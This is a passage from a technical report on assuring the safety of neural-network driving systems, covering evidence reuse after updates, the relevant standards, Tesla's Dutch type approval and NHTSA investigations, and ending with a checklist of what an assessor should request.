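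Near misses can quickly reveal a change after an update. If the gap is under a second in 1% of critical encounters, the fleet has about 30 near misses in three days. An alarm set at 45 near misses over that period would go off less than 1% of the time if the rate had not changed, and would catch a doubling of the rate with 98% probability. Collisions at the target rate are 1,000 times rarer, so the same comparison would take more than eight years. Near misses are still a poor guide to cases where the network ignores a pedestrian completely. Carlson's histograms of the time between violations could show the same kind of change if the maker kept a separate histogram for each software version.

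A maker should log the type of each failure, the software version and the driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad found that data without failure types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an analyst tries to use it cautiously. Without the version and conditions, the maker can't tell which evidence still applies after the next update.

### New cities and new vehicles

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies the same readiness analysis to safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicle models. Favarò and colleagues add that Waymo uses data from earlier configurations only while they "remain behaviorally relevant". They publish no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the old data receives.

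When the same software moves to a new city, the maker can put new encounter rates into the situation tree, as with the district that has more hidden pedestrians. The failure probabilities may change too, since pedestrians are harder to see at night in a city with poor street lighting.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much weight to give evidence from past driving when only the conditions change. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that the car performs no worse in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as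 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less. The method doesn't yet cover software updates that coincide with the change in conditions.

Counting roughly eight scenarios tested before the update as equivalent to one tested after it seems sensible, but this depends on the assessor's list of adverse conditions. A monolithic network may have trouble with a condition that isn't on the list, such as hard shadows on a summer afternoon.

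Moving the network to a new vehicle can change more than moving it to a new city. Moving the cameras from a low car to a tall van alters every image the network receives, and a heavier vehicle takes longer to stop. Even if the network's weights stay the same, the maker should treat earlier driving results as it would after retraining.

### A rule for sorting the evidence

The maker should keep a piece of evidence if the update couldn't have affected what the evidence measures. If it could have, the maker may use the evidence at a discount, provided it can defend a figure for its confidence that the new version is no worse. Otherwise, the maker should discard the evidence. The table applies this rule to the running example after retraining, with the same car in the same district.

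| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reliability data for the brakes, steering and computer | Keep |
| Counts of pedestrians who step out on the car's routes | Keep |
| Recorded and staged encounters, as test material | Keep, but run them again |
| An unchanged checker's results on staged bad paths | Keep |
| Rate of critical encounters | Discount, since the new version may drive faster or slower |
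| Share of real failures that the simulator reproduces | Discount until the team repeats the check with the new version |
| Clean driving by the previous version | Discount if regression and silent tests support a figure, otherwise discard |
| How often the checker misses the network's own failures | Discard, since the new network may fail in other places |
| Clean driving from before a change of architecture | Discard |

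The maker should set the discount before it sees the new version's results, or it will be tempted to choose whatever figure completes the test. The discount also has to grow with each release. If each update has a 5% chance of making the car worse, there is a 74% chance that none of a year's six updates did, so last year's driving should count for much less than last month's.

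## Presenting the evidence to an approval authority

The evidence a maker has to show an authority depends on whether the car still has a driver. In driver assistance, a person supervises the system and stays responsible, so the collision rate reflects that person's corrections. If the car is driverless, the network and any checkers have to meet the target alone. Tesla's European approval and Wayve's London taxi service both involve supervised driving, so neither shows how an authority would judge the network without a driver.

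### What the standards require

None of the main standards requires a maker to draw a fault tree of a driving network. ISO 26262 comes closest, grading hazards from A to D and highly recommending a deductive analysis for the two strictest grades, C and D. A deductive analysis starts from a failure and works back to its causes, and a fault tree is the usual example. A maker that uses another method has to justify the choice.

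| Document | Fault tree | Analysis by component | Evidence about the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Usual choice at the strictest grades | Required for electrical and electronic parts | Required in addition |
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Covers insufficiencies of parts and of the whole vehicle | Required before release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Expected for the AI component, whatever its size | Can support the argument |
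| ISO/TS 5083 | Optional | Expected as part of the design work | Expected |
| UL 4600 | Optional | Requires hazard analysis but leaves the method open | Accepted as part of a safety case |

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance for systems that drive without constant supervision. The US standard UL 4600 covers vehicles that no human supervises and is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail threshold, so a maker can present the network as a single event in the fault tree if it can defend the failure probability it assigns to that event.

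The UN's vehicle regulations also allow a choice of analysis method. Regulation No 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. The authority has to inspect the maker's safety analysis, which can use FMEA, a fault tree, STPA or a similar process. A broader UN regulation for automated driving combines a safety case, tests, an audit of the maker's safety management, and monitoring after approval.

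### Hardware, network and driver in one tree

The hardware and the learned behaviour should be separate branches of the tree, because they need different evidence. An ordinary fault tree with reliability data still works for the hardware.

ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, which at the strictest grade may violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Even if every such violation caused a collision, the hardware would use less than a tenth of the running example's allowance of one collision in 10 million hours. The rest is available for the learned behaviour, for which the standard supplies no failure rates. An analyst can easily leave a failure out of both the hardware branch and the learned-behaviour branch. A broken camera belongs in the first, and a working camera blinded by the sun belongs in the second.

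The fault tree for a supervised car needs another branch for the driver. A collision then occurs only if the network fails and the driver does not prevent it. If the running example's network fails in 1 of every 1,000 critical encounters, the driver may miss at most 1 in 100 of those failures. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 staged failures without a collision.

The failures have to surprise the driver, and someone who has been surprised once will watch more closely afterwards. The maker therefore needs about 300 different people, preferably owners who have used the system for months. This is a small experiment compared with 30 million hours of driving. It also avoids the independence problem, because it measures how drivers respond when the network has failed. But the result applies only to the kinds of failure the maker staged. A driver may have several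 seconds to react if the car doesn't slow for a distant pedestrian, and almost none if it swerves.

### The legal basis for Tesla's approval

On 10 April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted type approval to the system that Tesla then called FSD Supervised. RDW stresses that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. A type approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle or component meets the rules, and makers need one before they sell in the EU. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards.

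Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation No 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. *Briefing*, by the road safety campaign group ETSC (European Transport Safety Council), explains that these systems can control steering and speed together but legally count as help for a human driver. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the exemption for new technologies that conflict with existing rules. Article 39 doesn't mention fault trees, but it requires the maker to explain the conflict, describe how it ensures at least equivalent safety, and present test results that prove it.

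Tesla requested five exemptions and submitted evidence for each. The table combines the first two, which cover the same behaviour on motorways and on other roads.

| What Tesla wanted the car to be allowed to do | Evidence Tesla offered | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself without asking for hands on the wheel | 99% fewer minor collisions in motorway lane changes than in manual driving, and 95% fewer on other roads | How many collisions the supervising driver prevented |
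| Start manoeuvres even after signs of driver distraction | Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of a driver-monitoring warning | Whether those drivers could have taken over |
| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving | Whether the remaining events were safe |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit traffic | At or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases | Whether the car could still have stopped in time |

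All of this evidence describes the car and its driver together. The 2.5% share amounts to about 12.8 million lane changes, and the count comes from the North American driver-monitoring system. In Tesla's European evidence on attention, over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check before crossing a lane line. That figure is a poor guide to what a tired owner will do, because a glance at the car's screen counted as a check and the drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles.

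Tesla argues that its network conflicts with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it plans paths by continuous probabilistic optimisation. That is a good reason not to describe the network's decisions as a list of rules, but a weaker reason to lift limits on how the car behaves, because engineers can measure speed, sideways acceleration and the timing of a warning whatever software produces them. Tesla later accepted a tighter limit on speed.

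### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion on 16 June 2026, describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and reports more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis.

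RDW compared Teslas that have the system with recent Teslas that don't and that meet European safety rules. This avoids comparing new cars with a much older national fleet, which was one of the problems with Tesla's American crash claims. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and 4,500 track scenarios, and that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 compliance requirements.

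RDW investigated the system seriously and did more than accept the maker's figures, but testing alone couldn't have established a very low failure rate. If each of 1,000 runs had contained one critical encounter and the car had passed them all, we could be 95% confident that the failure probability was below about 3 in 1,000. That limit is 300 times the running example's budget. The 4,500 track scenarios would lower the limit to about 1 in 1,500. RDW was judging a driver-assistance system against Article 39, so it did not have to show that the network could meet such a budget by itself.

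When the approval authority, RDW, announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote only that the system was "at least as safe". Both times it cited strict driver monitoring as the reason. In the fault tree, that is evidence about the driver's branch and provides little information about how often the network fails.

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". With none reported, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one such incident per 8 million km. At an average of 40 km/h, 24 million km is 600,000 hours of driving, a fiftieth of what the running example requires. RDW's statement doesn't define a relevant incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the term includes a driver braking at the last second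 for a pedestrian.

The published distances also need explaining. Tesla gives about 1.28 million km for its European engineering fleet, Electrek gives 1.6 million km of testing on EU roads, and RDW gives 1.8 million km. The totals may end on different dates or include different vehicles. An assessor would need to know which software versions each total covers.

RDW says that makers share commercially sensitive information with it and that it cannot always disclose the substance. Its two statements omit the test protocols, pass criteria, observed failures and software versions, and don't indicate whether Tesla submitted a fault tree. The confidential file may contain one, particularly for the hardware, but the public case is based on tests and comparisons of the whole car.

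Tesla's fixed-route tests show why the missing criteria matter. Tesla reports that the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and 99.7% of crosswalk tests, with no safety-critical event. About 77 roundabout tests and 3 in every 1,000 crosswalk tests therefore did not pass. In these tests, the car may have driven clumsily but harmlessly, or a trained driver may have stepped in early enough to prevent harm. Only the second case belongs in the fault tree, as a network failure.

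### The safety council's objections

*Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter from ETSC to the European Commission, lists nine questions that ETSC had put to RDW. ETSC asked for evidence that the system adds safety beyond the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires, and for data on how hands-off driving affects reaction times. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states.

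Some partial answers are available. RDW now requires reports once a month instead of once a year. Tesla reports driving in eight European countries and breaks down its fixed-route results by weather and time of day. The reaction-time data, which an analyst would need for the driver's branch, remain unpublished.

ETSC also cites two US investigations of the system and a finding by the US accident investigator that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes. RDW generally holds that the American and European software versions are not comparable. This equally limits the weight of the US investigations as evidence against the European version and of Tesla's billions of American miles as evidence in its favour. An authority that accepts one kind of US evidence needs a specific reason to exclude the other, such as a change that removes the fault under investigation.

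In June the council wrote to national ministers, urging them not to recognise the Dutch approval until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026) also points out that Europe has no independent body to investigate these systems in service. This matters in practice because someone has to establish after a crash whether the network, the driver or both failed, and the maker currently holds most of the recordings.

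The council's objection to the procedure matters beyond Tesla because a decision based on confidential evidence about one product could shape the rules for every manufacturer. If the EU grants the exemption, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules, here by proposing amendments to UN Regulation No 171.

### Changes before the EU vote

Countries can recognise the Dutch approval for their own roads while the EU decides. Twelve had done so by the start of December, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it lapse after six months, the Danish road authority told Mannes and Roy (2026).

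Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they had considerable influence over the terms. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the German transport minister backed approval on 6 October, after Tesla and the ministry agreed that the car could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Tesla also offered to rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving.

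According to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved changes including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%. The margin now returns to zero every time the car starts. Above 130 km/h, drivers have to hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier.

An analyst can work out how these changes affect the tree. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old margin would have allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, braking takes about 27 metres from the higher speed and 15 from the lower. At the lower speed, some failures to brake early enough would no longer end in a collision, and the driver would have more time to correct others. The authorities obtained these changes without knowing how the network represents a pedestrian.

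The changes also make the car under consideration in the EU vote slightly different from the one RDW approved in April. Reusing the older evidence seems reasonable for the lower speed limit, because the limit restricts the car without retraining the network. If the same release contained a retrained network, the maker would have to justify that change separately.

Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France announced on 4 December that it would vote for authorization. The French transport ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. The committee of member states meets on 15 December. Two days before the French announcement, Jakobi cited a Commission letter stating that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

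### Wayve's taxis in London

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a trained driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the driver is legally required because Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs. Under that licence, a driver has to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and stay legally responsible throughout the journey.

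Britain had opened another route on 15 May, a permit scheme for automated passenger services that allows trials with or without a safety driver. By early September, no operator had completed the scheme's first stage in London. The private hire licence is therefore not evidence that an authority has accepted a failure rate for Wayve's network operating without a driver.

The service can still produce evidence about the network if the company records every takeover and can simulate what would have happened without it.

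The published safety framework that includes change impact analysis uses Wayve's system as its case study. The framework is only a plan for a safety argument, so an assessor would still need the results for the version of the system used in the taxis. For full authorisation, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the whole vehicle to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is more demanding than matching the average driver.

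### US investigations that begin with behaviour

NHTSA, the US regulator, starts with something the car did and looks for the cause. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mainly concerns cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes. The investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and opened with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

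An investigator can recognise these events without knowing the software's architecture, which makes them suitable top events for a fault tree. Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. Because failures can cluster like this, an average rate can conceal a place where the car fails often. Some of the lane changes reportedly gave the driver little notice or chance to intervene, so an analyst can't assume that drivers would catch them as often as they catch ordinary mistakes.

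The reports can't establish a failure rate, because they don't show how many violations went unreported or how far the cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for the miles driven with the system on and off, and for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, what path it planned, what it showed the driver and what the driver did.

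NHTSA is in effect asking for the branches below the top event. Tesla may be able to supply some of them, since the car displays traffic lights and logs its planned path. If the display showed green when the light was red, investigators would have a plausible cause. They would still need to establish that the planned path depended on the displayed color.

Another investigation is closer to conventional component analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might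 have affected three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how often this detector was right and wrong, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately. It also asked for the distances at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, or for comparable data if Tesla has not measured them. It asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal performance documents, and to provide any comparisons between versions.

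The detector is a good candidate for a basic event even if the driving network is monolithic. "Visibility is poor and no warning appears" has a clear definition, and people can label recordings to check it. Suppose that the running example's car has a driver who always responds to a timely warning and, as a cautious assumption, never prevents a collision without one. Visibility is poor in 1% of critical encounters, the network fails in 5% of those, and the detector misses 1 in 10. The car then has

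$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 50 \text{ collisions in a million encounters}$$

which is five times its budget. If the detector missed only 1 in 100, the total would fall to 5 in a million. As with any checker, the detector's miss rate has to come from encounters in which the network fails, because the two use the same cameras and glare could defeat both.

NHTSA is also considering whether to grant a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation supported by three links to video footage. The alleged behaviour is easy to check against a speed log and the school zone's hours.

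### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should first get the maker to state the claim in one sentence, including whether a driver supervises, where the car will operate and the collision rate it is allowed. The table lists what to request next for the driverless version of the running example.

| Request | A sufficient answer | A reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| The fault tree, with every undivided event marked | The network is one event, allowed 9.9 failures in a million encounters, and the hardware has the other 0.1 | Failure rates for internal layers, or a detection score used as a collision probability |
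| The independence argument, if there is a checker | A list of everything the two channels share, and a count of the checker's misses among the network's own failures | Two separate test results multiplied together |
| The test exposure | 300,000 critical encounters without a failure, in the same mix as on the road | Kilometres alone, or "tests" without a definition |
| The software version | A version for every result, and a discount for older results set in advance | One total that combines several versions |
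| The monitoring plan | Thresholds, separate analysis of recordings, and a named person who can stop the fleet | Reliance on crashes and customer complaints |

For a supervised car, the assessor should also ask for the driver experiment and the number of necessary takeovers. A maker that has only a combined collision rate can still seek approval for driver assistance, but it should not be able to use that rate later to justify removing the driver.

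The assessor should ask to see individual failures as well as totals. With thirty recordings of the network failing, and the conditions and software version for each, the assessor could check whether the situations in the tree cover the real causes and whether the simulator reproduces the failures. Unless its system is extraordinarily good, a maker that reports no failures has either driven too little to find any or defined failure too narrowly.

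The monitoring plan also needs a reporting interval that suits the size of the fleet. The running example's 100,000 cars have about 30,000 critical encounters a month. If an update made them ten times worse than the target, they would cause about three collisions before a monthly report and about 36 before an annual one. RDW's move to monthly reports is a sensible precaution for a new system, but a fleet this large also needs a near-miss alarm that can go off within days.
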